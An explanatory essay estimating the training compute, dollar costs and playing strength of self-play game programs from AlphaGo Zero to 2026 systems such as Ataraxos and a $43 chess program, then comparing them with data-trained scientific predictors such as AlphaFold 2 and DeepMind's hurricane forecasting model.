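The first two slopes disagree because each game in the long run took more compute. The long run's network had 40 blocks of layers instead of 20, so evaluating a position took about twice as much arithmetic. As a result, DeepMind's machines played about 0.7 million games a day, compared with 1.6 million in the short run. Weighting games by network depth makes their number grow between the runs by nearly the same factor as the number of days. Days are a good measure of compute only if both runs used similar hardware. The paper does not state whether they did, but the drop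 in games per day is about what one would expect if so. The slope of 1,150 is wrong as a measure of compute, but it does show how much the program gained per game when its network also doubled in depth.

Even the lower figures are probably too high. The ratings in the short run's chart come from games at 0.4 seconds a move, while the program rated 5,185 had five seconds a move, so part of the 885-point difference comes from longer searches.

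The long run's own training curve avoids this problem, because it was also measured at 0.4 seconds per move. After about 21 days, the run reached the level of AlphaGo Master, which is rated roughly 4,750 on Silver and Hassabis's chart and 4,858 in the tournament between programs. It gained 450 to 560 points for seven times as many days, or 530 to 660 Elo per tenfold increase. This is slightly steeper than in Hex and much steeper than in Connect Four.

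The two runs fit the pattern in the chess example. The short run passed AlphaGo Lee, and so roughly the best human, after 36 hours. DeepMind trained a network twice as deep for about 27 times that long to produce a program rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Two runs can't show that the relationship is a straight line, however, and ratings from games between related programs tend to exaggerate gains, so the slope against human opponents could well be lower.

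## What superhuman play costs to reach

An outside estimate from 2018 put the price of repeating AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run at $35 million. In 2026 Braun trained a chess program for $43.20, and it too probably plays better than any human. Self-play has become much cheaper, but the roughly 800,000-fold difference between these prices overstates the drop, because the two programs play different games at different strengths and the prices come from very different rental markets.

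Most published cost figures cover only the final training run. They leave out the developer's earlier experiments to decide how to set up that run, and what users pay to run the trained program. They also leave out the cost of replication, which is usually lower because a group repeating the result already knows that the method works.

### AlphaGo Zero in dollars

Most of the cost of an AlphaZero-style run goes into playing the games, so a simple product gives a good estimate:

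games × moves per game × hours per move × chips per machine × price of a chip per hour

The hours per move depend on how many simulations the search runs and how fast the hardware evaluates positions.

The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) applies this method to the three-day run. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games and 0.4 seconds a move. At an average of 211 moves a game, that makes 414 million seconds, or about 115,000 hours on one machine. To finish in 72 hours, DeepMind would have needed about 1,595 machines. With four TPUs (Google's AI chips) per machine at $6.50 per TPU per hour, the run would cost $2.99 million. The 40-day run had 29 million games and a network twice as deep, which roughly doubles the time per move, so it would cost $35.4 million.

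DeepMind did not publish the number of machines. The same calculation for the long run gives about 1,400.

### AlphaGo Zero in arithmetic operations

Prices change, so researchers often count arithmetic operations (FLOP) instead. The long run's network had about 80 layers, each of which applied some 590,000 weights at each of the board's 361 points. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so evaluating a position took about 34 billion operations. The whole run then comes to

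29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 34 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The same count for the three-day run gives 2.8 × 10²².

Published estimates of the compute used in the long training run are similar. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, uses 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half the direct count. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Carey was writing about OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which aims only to be right within a factor of two or three, so the difference is within its margin of error. According to the research group Epoch AI, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first AI systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier system.

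Nearly all of this compute went into playing games. Each self-play move took 1,600 evaluations of the network, while updating the network on one position takes about as much compute as three evaluations. An estimate that leaves out the games will be far too low. A table by Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaZero, which is about what the updates would need without the games. Its 44 million chess games alone, at about 100 moves each and 800 simulations a move, would have taken around 10²² FLOP.

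The operation count also suggests that the $35 million estimate is too high. In the three-day run, each of DeepMind's machines performed about 68 trillion operations a second. The TPU that Google rented out for $6.50 an hour in 2018 was a board of four chips with a peak speed of 180 trillion operations a second. OpenAI typically assumes that programs reach a third of a processor's peak, which would be 60 trillion for this board. One board could therefore have done most of the work of one of DeepMind's machines, but the blog post multiplies the price by four. Renting enough boards to match DeepMind's machines would have cost about $0.8 million for the three-day run and $10 million for the long one.

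DeepMind probably paid less. Carey guesses that Google's internal cost of computing was a tenth of the cloud price, which would reduce the uncorrected $35 million to about $3 million. Carey puts the whole project, including earlier experiments, at roughly $10 million. Hassabis valued the hardware at $35 million according to Carey, or $25 million according to a message by Pascutto. Neither figure is the cost of a run, because DeepMind could use the same hardware for other projects.

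### ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo

Two days after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Pascutto calculated how long an amateur replication would take. A high-end consumer graphics card needed 9.3 seconds for a self-play move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds. At that speed, one card would need about 1,700 years to play 29 million games. Pascutto expected 10 to 80 volunteers, who would need 20 to 170 years. He asked other programmers to find a mistake in the calculation.

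They suggested starting smaller instead. A network with half the layers and half the width would cut the computation by a factor of about eight, and Pascutto thought that searches of 400 simulations would cut it by another factor of four. He soon started Leela Zero on this plan. Volunteers played the self-play games on their own computers, and the project moved to larger networks as progress slowed. Leela Zero came third in a tournament for Go programs in April 2018, about half a year after it started. By the time the project ended in early 2021, volunteers had contributed more than 20 million games. The project's cost in money is unknown because no one was billed for the whole effort.

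Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. It won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and about 98 per cent of its games against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero. Cloud companies charged around $3 an hour for a V100 at the time, so the training run would have cost about $1.9 million at that rate.

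KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo in 2019 after training for 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. At the same price per GPU-hour, that training would cost about $37,000, a fiftieth of the cost of ELF OpenGo's. Both projects used V100s, so none of the saving came from cheaper hardware.

Wu, KataGo's developer, measured where some of the saving came from by removing one change at a time in shorter runs. The table gives the estimated increase in compute needed to reach the same strength without each change.

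| Change in KataGo | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, such as whether a ladder works | 1.55 times |
| Mixing short and long searches in self-play | 1.37 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing exploration, then removing its effect from the training targets | 1.25 times |

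The largest reduction in compute came from giving the network more to learn from each game. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to forecast the winner only from final results, and a single result gives little information about which of 200 moves mattered. KataGo's network was also trained to predict which player would end up with each of the 361 points, so if it misjudged a group in one corner, the error showed up in that corner. These extra predictions add little compute to training and almost none to self-play.

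KataGo saved compute by making most self-play moves after a short search and only about a quarter after a long one. Only the long searches served as training targets for the network's move probabilities, but the short ones let the program finish more games and so gave it more results to learn from.

The six factors multiply to about nine, which leaves a factor of five or six between KataGo and ELF OpenGo unexplained. Part of that probably came from starting KataGo with a small network, which plays games quickly while it learns the basics, and moving to larger ones later.

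Some of these savings depend on the game. Braun tried mixing short and long searches in chess and dropped it. The short searches took up 43 per cent of the planned search effort but produced no targets for the move probabilities, and extra results were less useful because chess games are short. Starting with a small network did work in chess.

### Stratego: from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, the cost of training fell by a factor of about 500 while playing strength rose. DeepMind trained DeepNash on 1,024 TPU nodes. DeepNash's corresponding author told Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues that this took two to three months, and their paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2026), puts the cost at $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. Their own program, Ataraxos, trained on 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, and a second network that predicts the opponent's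 hidden pieces trained on four H100s for another four days. Together, the two training runs cost less than $8,000.

DeepNash was also weaker than its 84 per cent score on the Gravon website suggests. Most players had left the site by the time of the test, and DeepNash's opponents were far from the top human level. They also did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

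Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player and is arguably the best in the game's history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 85 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

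The main difficulty in training for Stratego is that self-play can go in circles. If a bluff works, the program uses it more until its copies learn to call it. The program then drops the bluff and later learns it again. Ataraxos dampens these cycles with a penalty that keeps its play partly random. The penalty starts high and shrinks during training, along with the size of each training step. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the penalty too fast brought quick early gains but left the program predictable and unable to learn much more.

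Ataraxos also learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than the network predicted. This cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5 and, to the researchers' surprise, made the final program stronger. In training, Ataraxos picks its moves straight from the network, without the hundreds of simulations per move that AlphaZero runs. It uses search only in real games, where about 1.3 seconds of search per move on one H100 adds about 120 Elo points.

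Published figures roughly divide the saving into fewer games and a lower cost per game. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos on 163 million, a factor of about 34. The lower cost per game accounts for the remaining factor of about 15. Newer chips, the selective training and a simulator that runs on the graphics processor and was designed for about 10 million board updates a second all contributed to it. Sokota and colleagues do not separate these, so it is unclear how much came from hardware alone.

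The method also worked in other games with hidden information. In the two-player version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, it set a record with about a hundredth of the compute used by the previous best program.

### Generals.io on four graphics processors

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) applied several of these ideas to a real-time strategy game. In Generals.io, each player spreads an army across a grid, sees only the area around their own territory, and wins by capturing the opponent's base. The program learned without human games. It played only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing.

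Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors, or 672 processor-hours. Straka and colleagues do not give a price. Ataraxos's training cost about $2.60 per H100-hour, and H200s cost somewhat more, so this run probably cost around $2,000.

The program then played on the game's public ladder for two months, with its network frozen. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. Including some later games, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, a lead of about 180 Elo points. Against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, it won 32 games and lost 18, a lead of about 100 points. The second result is less certain, since a program that won only 51 per cent of its games in the long run could score that well with some luck.

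Both leads are much smaller than those in Go. The human standard is probably lower too, because Generals.io has several thousand active players and no long tradition of professional play. The result is still convincing for this game because the program beat its two strongest opponents over long series in which they could learn its habits.

Better engineering greatly reduced the time needed for simulation. The final program had trained on about 40 billion turns of play. An earlier simulator for the game ran 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread server and would have needed 52 days to produce that many, even without a neural network choosing the moves. The new simulator runs 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor, which cuts the same work to about 16 minutes. It is 78 times as fast as the old simulator on the same server, and the rest of the speedup comes from moving to a graphics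 processor. Almost all of the seven days therefore went into running and updating the network.

Selective training also helped Straka and colleagues, who halved the time for each round by keeping only the quarter of moves with the most surprising results. In one-day test runs, programs that discarded some of their moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of programs that learned from every move. The difference was much smaller after the same number of games, so most of the benefit came from fitting more games into a day.

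### A chess program for $43

Braun's chess program trained for 60 hours on a rented machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER graphics cards. The machine cost $0.72 an hour, or 9 cents per card, compared with about $2.60 an hour for one of Ataraxos's H100s. The program played 3.25 million games with roughly 100 billion simulations.

Braun's program has a rating of 3,251, based on 100 games against a version of Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. It won 25, drew 56 and lost 19. Braun took the limited Stockfish's rating of 3,230 from a published chart of Stockfish's strength at different limits. The margin of error of about 45 points accounts for luck in the match but not for errors in the chart. No human has tested the program in a match.

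AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 45,000 chip-hours. Braun's program took 480 chip-hours, but it was weaker than AlphaZero and is about 400 points below the top of the same Stockfish 13 scale.

Much of Braun's saving came from ordinary software engineering. In one comparison, a faster program for running the network evaluated 1.86 times as many positions per second, and storing most of the network's numbers in eight bits added another 14 to 39 per cent, depending on the network. Other ideas saved less than expected. Stopping searches early skipped 14 per cent of the simulations but made the whole training cycle only 3 per cent faster, because self-play was rarely the bottleneck.

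### OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Pluribus

Video games have been among the most expensive to master. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and Epoch AI lists it at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP and 1,536 chips. OpenAI did not publish a price, but running all 1,536 chips for the whole period would take 11 million chip-hours. Even half that many would cost over $5 million at $1 an hour. OpenAI also had to run the real game, which was not built for fast simulation. The 2018 version of OpenAI Five used 128,000 processor cores for this.

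AlphaStar's final training used 12 programs, each using 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a total of about 405,000 TPU-hours. As with AlphaGo Zero, the cost depends on what "TPU" means. If a TPU was a board of four chips at Google's list price of $8 an hour, the run cost $3.2 million and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it was a single chip, both figures are about a quarter as large.

At the other extreme, Pluribus learned six-player poker in eight days on one 64-core server without graphics processors. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at $144. They kept it low by training on a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands and bet sizes as the same. Pluribus then used search to refine its strategy during real games, using only two ordinary processors. The simplification relies on poker having only 1,326 possible two-card hands. A Stratego player faces more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the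 pieces, and earlier methods for games with hidden information need too much computation long before the number of possibilities gets that large.

| System | Game | Final training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | About 1,400 machines, 40 days | $10–35 million at 2018 cloud prices |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Up to 1,536 chips, 10 months | No published price; probably over $5 million |
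| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months | $3–4.5 million at 2025 prices |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 384 TPUs, 44 days | $0.8–3.2 million |
| ELF OpenGo (2018) | Go | 2,000 V100s, about 2 weeks | $1.9 million |
| KataGo (2019) | Go | About 27 V100s, 19 days | $37,000 |
| Ataraxos (2026) | Stratego | 16 H100s for 7 days, 4 for 4 days | Under $8,000 |
| Straka and colleagues (2026) | Generals.io | 4 H200s, 7 days | About $2,000 |
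| Pluribus (2019) | Poker | One 64-core server, 8 days | $144 |
| Braun (2026) | Chess | 8 consumer graphics cards, 2.5 days | $43 |

### Experiments, replications and running costs

The final run can be a small part of a project's compute. Straka and colleagues list 672 processor-hours for their final program and 2,878 for the other experiments in their paper, more than four times as many. They ran some of those experiments to explain the result rather than to reach it, and the list may not include every development run. Braun's $43.20 figure excludes four earlier training campaigns and all the smaller tests.

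OpenAI Five allows a direct comparison between the time and compute used to develop a system and those needed to train it again. During the original ten months of training, OpenAI kept changing the network and the game received updates. Its researchers carried the trained program over to each new version rather than start again. Later they trained a new program from scratch with the final set-up. This took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new program won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. The original compute figure therefore includes a good deal of experimentation, unlike most of the other figures in the table.

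None of the estimates includes salaries, which are now by far the larger expense for the cheapest systems. Ataraxos's $8,000 is less than a month's pay for many researchers, and its paper has six authors. The omission hardly matters for a $10 million training run.

Trained programs also need less hardware and power to run than they once did. A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows that AlphaGo Fan played on 176 graphics processors that drew over 40,000 watts. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs and about 10,000 watts, and AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs. The more recent Generals.io program played its ladder games on a laptop without a graphics processor and chose each move in about 32 milliseconds. Programs that need less computation to run also need less to train, since a self-play run consists mostly of the program playing.

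### How much came from hardware, and how much from better methods

AlphaGo Zero's operation count allows a rough estimate of what cheaper hardware contributed. An H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, the 40-day run would take about 280,000 processor-hours and cost about $730,000 at Ataraxos's rate. The same arithmetic cost $10 million to $35 million in 2018, so its price fell by a factor of roughly 14 to 48 in seven years. That rate is within the range Carey reported for past trends, a tenfold drop every 4 to 12 years.

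Better methods and software contributed at least as much in the two games that allow a comparison. KataGo, released a year after ELF OpenGo, needed a fiftieth of its compute on the same chips. In Stratego, the smaller number of games alone gave a saving of about 34 times. Developers seem to have used these savings mostly to use less compute. Epoch AI's dataset of AI systems above 10²³ FLOP lists no game-playing program after AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

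Comparisons across games are much weaker. Braun spent about 2 per cent of what the Generals.io run probably cost, but Braun used cheaper cards and could build on decades of chess research and on the methods of AlphaZero and KataGo, so the difference does not show that chess is easier. Pluribus's cost of $144 does not show that its method is better than AlphaStar's, because Pluribus's method would not work in StarCraft II. The best humans are also harder to beat in some games than in others, depending on how many people play the game seriously and how long they have studied it.

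AlphaGo Zero's long run produced a program far stronger than was needed to beat Ke Jie, while the Generals.io program is only 100 to 180 points ahead of its best opponents. A fairer estimate for human-level Go is half the cost of the three-day run, since AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. That is about $400,000 at the corrected 2018 rental price, or 4 per cent of the cost of the long run. Even then, the program would be strong only against normal play, since KataGo at its most expensive still lost to opponents who knew about its weakness with rings.

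## Scientific prediction, where the training signal is data

The best-known scientific predictors learned from data rather than self-play. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that other scientists had measured, and it can't get more of them by playing games. Predicting a protein's shape involves no opponent, and no easily computed set of rules gives the correct shape at the end of a run. People often mention AlphaFold together with AlphaGo, and the two projects share several researchers, including David Silver and Demis Hassabis.

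### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 distinct proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences.

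In principle, a program could generate its own training examples by simulating the physics of protein folding, much as AlphaZero generates games from the rules of chess. But self-play needs exact rules and fast simulation. Jumper and colleagues explain that the physical approach has proved very difficult because models of protein physics are not accurate enough and simulating even moderately sized proteins takes too much computation.

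AlphaFold 2 (2020) starts from a protein's sequence and a collection of similar sequences, mostly from other organisms. The similar sequences help because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together over evolution are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with any known structures of related proteins and outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen.

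In training, the program aligns the predicted and measured structures at each amino acid in turn, checks how far off the other atoms are, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The measured structure is the training target, as the search's probabilities and the game result are in AlphaZero. The program also hides amino acids in the related sequences and trains the network to fill them in, which requires no measured structures.

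### Learning from its own predictions

One step in AlphaFold 2's training resembles self-play. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on measured structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They kept only the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and the rest from measured structures.

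A network can learn from the answers of another network with the same design, partly because the second network has a harder task. It must reach the same answer from only a section of the protein and a sample of the full set of related sequences that the first network used. The confidence filter also removes many of the bad answers. AlphaFold 2 learns to predict its own accuracy, and this confidence score had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy on 10,795 recently measured protein chains.

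To measure how much this step contributes, Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2 with versions that lacked individual parts of the method. They plot the gain and describe it as considerable, but also write that the network reaches high accuracy when trained only on measured structures. The step therefore improved a system that already worked, whereas AlphaZero would have had nothing to learn from without self-play.

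The other difference is that AlphaZero plays each game to the end and the rules supply the true result, which corrects a bad forecast. AlphaFold 2 has no such check on its predictions, so if the first network is confident and wrong, the second network learns the mistake. Repeating the step might help a little, but every round would rely on the same measured structures, so there is little reason to expect the long climb that AlphaZero gets from its games. (DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, which look for algorithms and proofs, can check their answers exactly and are closer to AlphaZero in this respect.)

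### How the protein contests work

Most of the evidence about AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They release the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, while fully automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. No team can have trained on these structures, because they were not public when the predictions were made.

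The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted backbone over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60 per cent of a protein is within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all of it within 8 Å, the score is about 84.

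Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on the same problem, gives a rough guide to these scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, those with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. Scores above 90 also require the small details to be right.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018. The original AlphaFold used a network to predict the distances between amino acids, then a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, it trained on 29,427 structures and made highly accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 hardest domains, more than any other group. A domain is a part of a protein that folds more or less independently, and the hardest ones had no similar known structure to copy from.

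AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, called the result "roughly two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)". The estimate compares AlphaFold's gain in average GDT_TS on the hardest proteins with the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The second-best team improved by almost exactly one contest's worth, and AlphaFold added nearly as much again. AlQuraishi warned that the baseline covers very few contests and that the difficulty of the proteins varies. Accuracy had hardly changed in the ten years before 2012, so a longer baseline would make the 2018 result look like many more contests' worth of progress. But the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as the 2018 gain, so AlphaFold's progress looks ordinary if it is compared with that period alone.

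The 2020 result was much more unusual. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021), Jumper and colleagues report a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and scores above 90 for 58 of 92 domains.

| Measure in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next-best group |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

AlphaFold 2's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beat the average entry, averaged about 2.7 over 92 domains, compared with about 1 for the next group. This measure depends on how good the other entries were, so the errors in ångströms are better evidence of accuracy. The first AlphaFold had the best prediction for a third of the proteins, while AlphaFold 2 had the best for 88 of 97 by AlQuraishi's count and for all but four by the organisers' count.

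In 2018 AlQuraishi expected the overall shapes to be right by about 2022, and most scores to pass 90 only in the late 2020s, about ten years away. Most scores passed 90 in two years. Because the contest is held every two years, AlphaFold 2 made about five contests' worth of progress in one by this reckoning, though AlQuraishi did not do this conversion. The ten-year figure was only one expert's expectation, and AlQuraishi had not published it in advance.

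The organisers' own trend is similar. For the hardest proteins, the best predictions scored just over 60 on average in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. Other groups also improved, and by 2020 the automatic servers were about as good as the best entries of 2018. AlQuraishi thought the second-best group was roughly on the path that had seemed likely before AlphaFold 2. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on how one measures the earlier trend, but the field apart from DeepMind seems to have been progressing at a fairly normal rate.

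### Why "beyond human" is hard to define here

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP's "human" category, which allowed people to adjust the predictions, though they rarely did. Manual work on three proteins raised the average score by 1.14 points over the automatic system as it stood when CASP released each protein, but by only 0.01 points over the improved automatic system that DeepMind had by the end of the contest.

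AlphaFold 2's rivals were also people using software. Nobody competes by working out a protein's shape from its sequence unaided, so there is no equivalent of Ke Jie or Magnus Carlsen. The gap between 244.0 and 90.8 is therefore more like AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish than its lead over a human champion.

The nearest thing to a human standard is a laboratory measurement of the protein's structure. AlphaFold 2 is far faster, taking about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids. It can't be shown to be more accurate, because its predictions are scored against the measurement. Even if a prediction is closer to the true structure, any difference from the measurement counts as an error.

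AlphaFold 2's prediction for a protein labelled T1029 scored very badly, but it fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. After other researchers reanalysed the data, the prediction scored 89 against the new structure. Crystals cause a subtler problem, because neighbouring molecules can push parts of a protein out of their usual shape. One assessor looked at 105 amino acids where good predictions differed from the measured structure and found that 64 were close to points of contact with neighbouring molecules.

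Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate that errors of this kind limit scores to about 90 in practice, and about two-thirds of the 2020 targets had a prediction above that. As in checkers, scores have little room left to rise. A GDT_TS of 92 shows that a prediction is about as good as a measurement, but the score can't show how much better a later system is.

### The contests since 2020

Predictions for single proteins have hardly improved since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. They attribute this to experimental error, since most predictions probably match the measurements as closely as that error allows. There were fewer bad predictions in 2024, as one would expect if the top scores could not rise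 further. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes single-domain prediction as nearly solved, and the best entries in 2024 got every fold right.

Many proteins work in groups called complexes, which are harder to predict. Predictions became much better in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that two years later the leading teams could predict only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2, but Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates, so more test-time compute made up for an older network, as it did in Hex.

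For the 2026 contest, the organisers chose areas where current methods fail, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and very large proteins. The 2024 results had suggested a plateau, according to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026). Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of their results. A ranking doesn't show how accurate the winner was, and because the organisers sought difficult proteins, average scores from 2026 will not be directly comparable with those from 2024.

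### What AlphaFold 2 cost to train

AlphaFold 2 needed far less training compute than AlphaGo Zero. Jumper and colleagues trained each network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of about 123 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, the run comes to

64 chips × 41 trillion × 950,000 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than 1 per cent of the 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. At $8 an hour for a board of four chips, the price used above for AlphaStar, it would cost about $34,000. The finished system had five networks, and a sixth made the predictions for self-distillation, so the total might be around $200,000 if each took a full run. As with the game-playing systems, this excludes the cost of experiments. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that OpenFold,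 an academic project to reproduce AlphaFold openly, needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, and that drug companies helped provide it.

Training AlphaFold 2 took little compute mainly because laboratories had already produced the training data. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own by playing games, which used nearly all of its compute. If each of the 100,000 protein structures AlphaFold 2 learned from took one person six months, they represent 50,000 person-years of work. The low compute figure therefore doesn't mean that protein structure was an easier problem than Go.

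### Hurricane forecasts against human forecasters

Weather forecasting has a better human baseline. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish an official forecast of each storm's path and strength, and anyone can later check it against the storm's actual path. DeepMind's WeatherNext also predicts path and strength and, like AlphaFold, learned from records rather than self-play. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the training data as nearly 20 terabytes of information about the global atmosphere and a database of almost 5,000 past storms.

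Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model was the best of 11 models in 2025 and also beat the official forecast. It has done so again in 2026. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry gives figures up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's, with the largest lead at five days. The two were about level on intensity. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on did better than both.

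These figures cover only part of the season, but DeepMind's model has led on storm tracks two years in a row, which is unlikely to be luck. The comparison is between the model alone and official forecasters who could consult it along with their other sources. According to Google DeepMind, the model helped them predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Forecasters without any computer models would presumably do much worse.

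Part of the gap comes from a difference in aims. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, while the forecasters deliberately change theirs gradually, accepting slightly larger errors, because officials use it to decide on evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average error, but its forecasts at first jumped around erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A 30 per cent smaller error is a real advantage, but decisions based on the model's forecasts wouldn't necessarily improve by the same amount.

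DeepMind reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext's three-day forecasts were as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. It equates this extra day with about ten years of progress at the rate of the past two decades. The comparison is with other models, not with human forecasters.

### What limits the margin in prediction

A self-play system can generate more games whenever it needs them, but a scientific predictor learns from measurements, which usually accumulate slowly. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and WeatherNext's set of 5,000 tropical cyclones can grow by at most about a hundred a year.

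In the 2024 contest, deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that far fewer RNA structures are available for training, although RNA may also be harder to predict. Drug design provides more direct evidence that additional data helps. A group of drug companies trained OpenFold's latest model with more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures, and it clearly outperformed models that had only public data, according to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which summarises an article in *Nature*.

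A trained predictor also needs data about each new case. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. General-purpose AI agents have a similar dependence. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to protein databases but much worse without them.

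Errors in the measurements limit the margin that anyone can observe. Suppose a prediction is typically off by m and the measurement by e, and the two errors are unrelated. The typical disagreement between them is then

√(m² + e²)

If a model and a measurement have independent errors of 1 Å each, they disagree by 1.41 Å. Halving the model's error reduces the disagreement only to 1.12 Å, so the score understates the improvement. Even a perfect model would still differ from the measurement by 1 Å. Noise is less of a problem for training, because errors in different measurements can partly cancel out. A model may therefore become more accurate than many of the measurements it learned from, as T1029 suggests.

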